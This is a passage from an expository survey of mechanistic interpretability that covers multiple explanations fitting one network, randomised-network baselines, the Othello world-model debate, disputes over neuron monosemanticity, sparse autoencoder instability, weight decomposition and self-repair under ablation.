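Grouping the answers by meaning put widely varying computations in the same group, and grouping them by computation mixed answers with different meanings. The researchers therefore used a method that penalises differences in both meaning and computation within a group, and also penalises having many groups. For a question about who sang a certain song, the coarsest groups separated solo artists from bands and one formatting style from another, but the artists named varied widely within each group.

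To check whether the groups reflected causes, Cho and colleagues took the five or ten strongest features from a representative answer in each group. They weakened or strengthened these features and measured how the logits of the group's answers changed. The correlation between the strength of the intervention and the change in logits was 0.20 to 0.39 for the joint groups, depending on the settings, and −0.13 to 0.05 for groups based on meaning alone. This comparison favours the joint groups, because grouping by meaning ignores the attributions that supply the features. A fairer baseline, using features from a randomly chosen answer in the same joint group, gave correlations of 0.10 to 0.23.

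The interventions show that some of the features influence which answers the model prefers. They are weaker evidence that the model computes the same meaning in different ways. The formula measures effects on the particular words of an answer, so two paraphrases can get different values of aⱼ just because they use different words.

### What averages conceal

An average score can hide large differences between items. Llama-3-8B's scores on three multiplication formats average 79 per cent, which isn't close to its accuracy on code or on word problems. Reporting each format separately solves this problem, but it can't reveal a difference in mechanism when the scores are equal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found the recipient in all 500 prompts with ordinary names and in all 500 with "Person X" and "Person Y", yet the circuits for these variants didn't transfer in either direction.

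A circuit built from edge scores averaged over prompts can hide which edges work together. Suppose one edge scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0 on the first half and 1 on the rest. Both average 0.5, so both may enter the circuit, and a researcher might think they are successive steps of one algorithm even though no prompt uses both. The circuit can also miss rare mechanisms. An edge that scores 2 on 5 per cent of prompts and 0 on the rest averages only 0.1, so it may not enter the circuit. If the circuit then failed completely on those prompts but matched the model on all the others, its faithfulness could still be about 0.95.

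## Can the same network support several incompatible explanations?

Researchers with full access to a network can read every activation, change any of them and rerun the computation. This lets them reject many explanations that behavioural tests cannot rule out. Several explanations can still fit the results, even for a network with only two hidden neurons.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

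Consider a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its hidden neurons are

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and it answers 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One possible explanation is the algorithm "let O be x₁ OR x₂, let N be x₁ AND x₂, and answer 1 if O is 1 and N is 0". To compare it with the network, a researcher needs to map activations to the algorithm's variables. Here O is 1 whenever h₁ is above zero, and N equals h₂.

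Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when the algorithm and the network, linked by such a mapping, respond to corresponding interventions in the same way. The usual test is the interchange intervention:

1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 1), and a source input, such as (0, 1).
2. Run the network on the base input, but replace h₂ with its value on the source input. Now h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so the network answers 1.
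3. Do the same to the algorithm. O is still 1 and N becomes 0, so the algorithm answers 1 too.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two answers agree.

The answers agree on all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, whether the researcher swaps O or N. The test can also reject an algorithm that computes XOR correctly. One such algorithm copies x₁ and then checks whether the copy differs from x₂. If h₁ is supposed to hold the copy, the answers agree on only 9 of the 16 pairs.

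However, a third algorithm also passes. In it, the hidden layer computes the whole answer, V, and the output layer only copies it. The mapping treats the two neurons as one unit and sets V to 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5. Swapping both neurons always produces the source input's answer, so IIA is again perfect. The first and third algorithms differ in whether the output layer does any logic. Most people would prefer the first, because in the third the mapping performs the last step of the computation, but this does not lower IIA.

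### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. Their first example computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried the two main strategies in mechanistic interpretability. One is to look for a circuit that reproduces the network's answers by itself, then work out what its neurons compute. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it could be running.

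| What the team looked for | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit alone gives the right answers | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | Each gate's values fit the neuron's activations | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Algorithms | Some mapping has perfect IIA | 2 of the 2 tried |
| Mappings for those algorithms | Perfect IIA | 159 |

The team then trained many networks on various logic gates. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the location-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

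In a slightly more realistic case, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. We don't know how such counts grow in language models, where nobody can list all the candidate circuits.

Not all of these explanations truly conflict. The team counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a value that passes unchanged from one layer to the next is present in both layers. The circuit test is also weak because it deletes everything outside the circuit and checks only the circuit's answers.

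The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Deleting either node leaves the output unchanged, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce it perfectly. A stronger test, in which a researcher sets a node's value directly, can distinguish them. If A is set to 1 when X is 0, the full network outputs 1 but the circuit {B} outputs 0, which rules out {B}. The matching experiment on B rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}.

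The paper calls this overdetermination, in which several causal pathways are each sufficient for the behaviour. Adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. The interventions to add are obvious in this example, but finding them is an unsolved problem in a large network, where a backup pathway may operate only on some inputs.

### Flexible mappings fit almost anything

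Interchange interventions are a stronger test than deletion, but their results depend on how the proposed algorithm's variables are mapped to the network. In large networks, researchers rarely expect one neuron to hold one variable, so they train an alignment map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

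Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
3. At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
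4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map act as a lookup table. Each set of activations identifies its input, so the map can assign the values the algorithm's variables should have on that input. A swap may then create a combination of values that no real input produces, but by the third assumption, the map can convert that combination into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. Because the map can supply these values and activations, the network need not contain the algorithm's intermediate steps.

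The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be learned from data, using the indirect object identification task and the Pythia family of language models. Their algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name. With a flexible, non-linear map, IIA reached 100 per cent in untrained, randomly initialised models of every size they tested. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. The IIA of a linear map roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only once training was complete.

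Flexible maps failed in some cases. IIA was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to train the map, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. In a separate task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation, equal or unequal. IIA for one of the three algorithms tested there stayed near 50 per cent even with a non-linear map. The researchers suspect that their map was still too small to find the fit that should exist according to the theorem.

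Restricting maps to linear ones avoids the theorem, because a linear map can rotate the coordinates of a layer but can't build a lookup table out of them. However, the restriction assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly, and it will hide a correct explanation if they don't. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and they found no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Linearity doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In the XOR network, V depends on a linear combination of h₁ and h₂, so the dubious third algorithm passes a linear test.

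### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found statistically significant activity in the salmon's brain because the analysis tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks. Maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier can look sensible even after researchers randomise its weights, and sparse autoencoders find seemingly interpretable features in untrained transformers.

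The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised versions of the network. If B such versions give scores T₁, …, T_B and the trained network scores T, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 networks are enough to get p below 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes. At every layer of BERT, an early language model, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing. But their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on randomised copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

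The other layers may still contain the information. A review containing "terrible" is probably negative, and random layers can preserve enough of the words for a probe to use. Comparing trained layers with random ones measures what training added. When a probe predicted where places are on a map, most of its success came from the vectors that represent the words. Random layers slightly degraded this information, while the trained layers slightly improved it.

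Random networks are therefore a good check on claims that a network has learned to compute something, but they don't show which of several mechanisms it learned. For example, a random network's failure to compute XOR doesn't show which algorithm a trained network uses to compute it. The paper acknowledges this and recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits just as well as the one they chose, along with the interventions they used and the kinds of explanation they considered.

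### What each kind of experiment can support

Researchers can also overstate a sound result. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* sorts claims by their place on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations at a layer predict refusal | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
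| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal on prompts like those tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: on a prompt where a jailbreak worked, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

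The paper treats counterfactual claims as exceptionally hard to establish. Part of the difficulty disappears for a fixed network, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, whereas nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. But the researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed. If other attention heads take over when one head fails, as in GPT-2 small, then whether the model's answer would have changed without that head depends on whether the others are allowed to respond.

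In a pilot study, a team compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. The wording of about half the claims suggested a stronger conclusion than the evidence supported. A typical example was a patching result described as "the circuit" for a behaviour, although patching cannot rule out other circuits. The team had to infer what verbs such as "encodes" meant, and some researchers may use them loosely by convention, so the study measures ambiguous wording more than false conclusions.

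### Does the Othello network have a board?

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns a network that plays Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C5, D6", without the board or the rules.

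On new games, the network's preferred move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. It hadn't simply memorised games. When the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02 per cent.

The network might keep track of the board and work out the legal moves from it, or it might use many statistical regularities in the move lists. Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, barely better than on a random network. Non-linear probes were wrong on 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on a random network.

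They then edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, which makes it unlikely that the network was recalling familiar positions.

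The linear probes had failed because of the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" refers to the discs of the player about to move. A linear probe then classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Adding a single direction to the activations at each layer changed a disc's owner as effectively as the earlier, more complicated edits. A researcher who used only linear probes and the labels "black" and "white" would have concluded that the network had no accurate representation of the board.

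These experiments are strong evidence that the network represents the board and that the representation affects its moves, but they don't show that every prediction depends on a complete board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg compared the first layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the board representation in late positions still changed the moves as expected, with only 0.112 errors on average. The researchers suggest that the network has several circuits, including simpler ones for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves.

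Other researchers have found many neurons that follow local rules. One responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result. Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) nevertheless describes the network as first updating a board and then using it to choose legal moves.

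"A board" and "many local rules" can both be right, because the network may use local rules to fill in the board and read moves from it. The explanations conflict only if the first means that all legal-move predictions depend on the board and the second means that some bypass it. The late-game results favour the second, though a network could identify the legal moves from a board that is still wrong on a few irrelevant squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg saw similar trends with looser versions of their test.

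In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained network uses the board when it learns something new. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a few examples. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two move lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards.

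The Othello models only weakly followed this pattern. They tended to group together positions with the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models' inductive bias, the kind of rule they tend to learn from limited data, was towards sets of legal moves rather than the board.

This finding is consistent with the intervention results. The original training rewarded the network only for predicting legal moves, so the network could compute a board and use it to find those moves, even if further training builds most easily on the list of moves. But the finding counts against saying the network has a "world model" if that means a general-purpose board that it will use for any new task.

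Changing the rules of the game could help settle the remaining questions. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of Othello-like games in which researchers can set separately how moves change the board and which moves are legal. If one network learned two games that update the board in the same way but allow different moves, researchers could test whether it computes the board once and uses the result for both games.

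### Choosing between explanations, or keeping several

Some researchers would choose the simplest explanation that fits, and simplicity is one of the explanatory virtues that Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend. This criterion excludes mappings that amount to large lookup tables, but it doesn't always leave just one explanation. In the network with two copies of its input, the smallest circuits are {A} and {B}, which differ only in name. Each also gives the wrong prediction when a researcher intervenes on the node it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that preferring the sparsest circuits left many candidates.

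Predicting the results of new tests is a better way to choose between explanations. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map looked perfect until they tested it on new names, as did {B} until someone set A to 1. Some of the remaining explanations may differ only in ways no experiment could reveal. Méloux and colleagues compare these to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Choosing between such explanations matters less, at least for anyone who wants to predict or control the network.

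On a pragmatic view, researchers don't need a unique explanation as long as the one they have serves their purpose. How much they need to know depends on that purpose. Knowing about A is enough to make the two-copy network output 1, because setting A to 1 always works. But stopping the network from ever outputting 1 requires knowing about B as well, because deleting A alone doesn't change the output. Similarly, finding one pathway may be enough to trigger a dangerous behaviour in a language model, but preventing the behaviour would require finding them all.

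*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method for testing whether two networks share an explanation without identifying what it is. The method makes variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, which should leave the explanation the same. It then checks whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. A network should be closer to its own variant about half the time if the two networks work in the same way, and nearly always if they work differently. The resulting score, called congruity, runs from 0 for clearly different to 1 for indistinguishable.

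The researchers tested the method on transformers with known algorithms, which they built to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the hand-written algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. With 100 variants of each, congruity was high between networks that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

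On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

The method still relies on some of the assumptions it was meant to avoid. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva needed to know which components were outside the circuit, which they took from the earlier studies. They also measured similarity by how well a linear transformation maps one network's activations to the other's, so two networks that store the same variables in different non-linear ways might look unrelated. If several explanations fit the small model, a high score doesn't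 show which of them to carry over to the large one.

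## Do learned networks have stable components?

The explanations in the earlier sections all name parts, such as an attention head that copies names or a neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180. They carry over to a new prompt or a new version of the model only if those parts are still there and still do the same work. A component can be stable in four ways:

- *Across inputs*: it plays the same role on different prompts.
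- *Across analyses*: researchers who repeat the analysis, perhaps with a different random seed or dataset, find it again.
- *Under removal*: it keeps its causal role when other components are missing.
- *Across training and networks*: it persists as training continues, and separately trained networks have it too.

A component can have one kind of stability without the others. A neuron has a fixed place in a model's weights, but its role may change from prompt to prompt. A sparse autoencoder feature may have a clearer role but be missing from the next autoencoder someone trains.

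### Does a neuron mean one thing?

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, appear to lack stability across inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, that fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still describe polysemanticity as widespread in language models, and they built a system of several AI agents to explain such neurons.

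In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* measured how many neurons in GPT-2 XL had a short explanation. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron from passages marked with the neuron's activations, then predicted the activations from that explanation alone. The explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7 per cent).

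Nick Cammarata, who started that project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind about neurons. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons are understandable and that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. According to Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL have just one main meaning.

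The rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent isn't due to chance, since the standard error for a sample of 500 is about 2 percentage points. But the two figures measure different things. The 2023 test required a short text to predict a neuron's activations numerically. For the new figure, Cammarata worked with modern AI tools and judged whether each neuron had one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes the same complaint about the essay's headline figure for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. A fair comparison would apply both tests to the same neurons.

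Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron can have a different job at each pole and both poles can still count as having one main job. The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the judge ignores it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the figures preliminary and warns against relying on a single score.

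He explains most of the remaining untidiness by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it grows. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He now thinks the cat and car neuron detects V shapes. It also fires for the corner of a pool table but not for a dobermann's face. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

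IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports an objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He says the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. A loose definition is a problem because someone with enough ingenuity could find a theme for almost any list. For example, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, with the proposed theme that Italy produces them all. A theme is informative only if it predicts which new inputs will activate the neuron, as the V shape does for pool tables.

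The dispute is partly about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria used to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or can't be split into smaller components. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

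That example comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that neurons have stable roles on the output side, and it is compatible with Liu and colleagues' view that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

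### Can descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tests descriptions by using them to make predictions. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but the team says some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

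AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random texts. This comparison is fairly easy because a description such as "Colorado" would separate most passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responded only to the state's ski resorts. A harder test used the description to simulate only the neuron's strong activations, token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron.

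Weak activations may matter little to a model's predictions. When Tigges and colleagues deleted the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the selected MLP blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models using the same 2.9 per cent limit on the increase in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore have cleaner neurons and still be harder to explain, because each prediction involves more of them.

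Nanda also objects, Hindustan Times reports, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might play another role when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Descriptions of single neurons can't rule this out. Tracing connections, as Tigges and colleagues do, could reveal such combinations, but only on inputs that someone examines.

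A network could use superposition in the vectors that carry information between layers even if its individual neurons were easy to interpret. In GPT-2 XL, these vectors have only 1,600 entries, but the network has 307,200 neurons, each of which adds its own direction to them. If most of those directions have distinct meanings, the vectors have to represent many more meanings than they have dimensions, which would make them hard to interpret.

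Attention heads can also keep their roles across inputs. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) compared two circuits in GPT-2 medium, one for finding the indirect object and one for a task about the colours of objects. Both tasks involve choosing an item from a list and copying it. About 78 per cent of the heads in the two circuits were the same. This is stronger evidence of stability than reuse across similar sentences, because the researchers found the heads' roles in one task and then recognised them in another.

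### Does another sparse autoencoder find the same features?

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations in terms of a learned dictionary of features, were meant to provide cleaner units than neurons, but these units are less stable across analyses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. They matched the features of two dictionaries to make the directions in each pair as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its match was close enough. For an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only 30 per cent were shared.

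The result held in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the coefficients agreed more often than the newer TopK type, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. The researchers conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

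Features that appear in only one dictionary may still be real. If a network had about 437,000 real features and each dictionary contained a random 131,000 of them, two dictionaries would share about 30 per cent of their entries. The overlap would then be low mainly because the dictionaries were too small. But if several different dictionaries describe the same activations equally well, using a larger one might not increase the overlap. The 30 per cent figure alone isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

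Dictionary size also affects which features appear. In *feature splitting*, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. "Mathematics" might become algebra, geometry and statistics. This is harmless if the narrow features form a neat hierarchy, but it leaves open which level the network uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so the Einstein feature isn't a basic unit if basic units can't be split.

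*Feature absorption* is more troublesome because it makes a feature's apparent meaning false. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found features that seemed to detect words beginning with a certain letter but failed to fire on some of those words. For example, the feature for words beginning with "s" didn't fire on "short", because a feature specific to "short" fired instead.

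The penalty on coefficients encourages this. Suppose the activation for "short" is u + v, where u is the direction for "begins with s", v is the direction for the rest of what the network represents about "short", and u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. A dictionary with separate entries for u and v needs two coefficients of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary whose entry for "short" points along (u + v)/√2 needs one coefficient of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Because "short" always begins with "s", merging the two directions loses no accuracy. The training objective therefore favours a dictionary whose "begins with s" feature is misleading, because it is inactive on "short".

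The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the data it was trained on. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are Highly Dataset Dependent*, examined a direction in a small chat model that affects whether it refuses requests. An autoencoder trained on a general collection of documents couldn't express that direction with a few interpretable features, while one trained on chat conversations did much better. A researcher who used only the first autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no simple representation of refusal.

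### Can better training repair the dictionaries?

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) addresses splitting and absorption by training several nested dictionaries. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations on its own, so training favours keeping general features in it, while the larger ones add detail. The method reduces absorption, but the full dictionary reconstructs the activations somewhat less accurately.

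Another approach limits which directions a dictionary may contain. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues (2025) require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations from image models, though one version allows some deviation. This makes dictionaries from different training runs more alike. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs. With suitable choices, they obtained an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features of TopK autoencoders on language model activations. This average can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent, which is the share of features above a threshold.

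Analyses can also easily agree for bad reasons. Two researchers who use the same random seed and settings will get the same dictionary, even if it is flawed. Restricting the directions can similarly make every run repeat the same mistake. Finding the same features repeatedly is therefore most convincing when the analyses could easily have disagreed and the features also pass intervention tests.

These problems are one reason for renewed interest in neurons, which can be studied without training a second network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they used the neurons to trace circuits. If explanations based on neurons and on features need a similar number of units, neurons have the advantage that everyone studying the model has the same list of them.

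### Decomposing the weights

Because the weights of a finished model are fixed, some researchers look for components there instead of in the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write a network's weights as a sum,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

and train the parts to meet three requirements. They have to add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be simple. A part can extend over several layers, so it could in principle contain a whole mechanism.

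That method was expensive and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, divide each weight matrix into simpler pieces and train a small function to estimate how much each piece matters on a given input, from 0 to 1. If the estimate for piece c on input x is g, the method multiplies that piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact. One with g = 0 can take any strength from nothing to full. Training requires the network's output to stay the same across these random changes, so a piece counts as unimportant only if the network works with any amount of it. This guards against calling a piece irrelevant just because one particular deletion happened to do no harm.

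Researchers have decomposed the weights of several toy networks and recovered their known mechanisms. For a real language model, nobody knows the right answer to compare the result with. The decomposition also depends on the training run that produces it and on how strongly that run rewards sparsity, so the components may not be stable even though the weights are.

### Training networks to have cleaner parts

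Developers can try to train a network that has clean parts, instead of looking for them in an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all of the weights to be zero, so each neuron could have only a few connections. For simple tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

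One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one early neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The team could check this account almost connection by connection. But sparse networks are much less efficient to train and run, and an explanation of a sparse network doesn't automatically apply to an ordinary one that does the same task.

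Cammarata reports that milder changes can also help. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable. After he made the kind of architectural changes that became standard because they help deep networks learn, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, with the same model size and amount of training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Whether a network has interpretable parts therefore depends partly on its design, and failing to find them in one architecture is weak evidence about whether others have them.

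### What happens when a part is missing?

Researchers who run ablation experiments assume that deleting a component reveals what it contributed. Wang and colleagues found that other heads in GPT-2 small take over when researchers disable the name movers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that this self-repair also occurs outside that circuit. They deleted whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, and compared each layer's direct contribution to the right answer's logit with how much that logit actually fell. Later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

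Let D be the layer's direct contribution to the logit and T the total fall in the logit when the layer is removed. The share of D that later layers restore is 1 − T/D. If D is 2 and later layers restore 70 per cent of it, T is 0.6, so a researcher who looked only at the output would estimate the layer's contribution as 0.6 instead of 2.

Some engineers use a technique called dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. The model in this study was trained without dropout but still compensated for damage. One reason is that some late MLP blocks normally push down the leading answer. When an earlier layer supports that answer less, these blocks push it down less, which hides part of the damage.

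Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar effects for single attention heads in several model families. Repair was imperfect and varied widely between prompts, sometimes more than making up for the loss. A routine step that rescales the final vector to a standard length restored up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, so this part of self-repair doesn't require a backup mechanism. If deleting a head shortens the vector from 10 units to 9, the rescaling multiplies everything that remains by 10/9, including any other support for the right answer.

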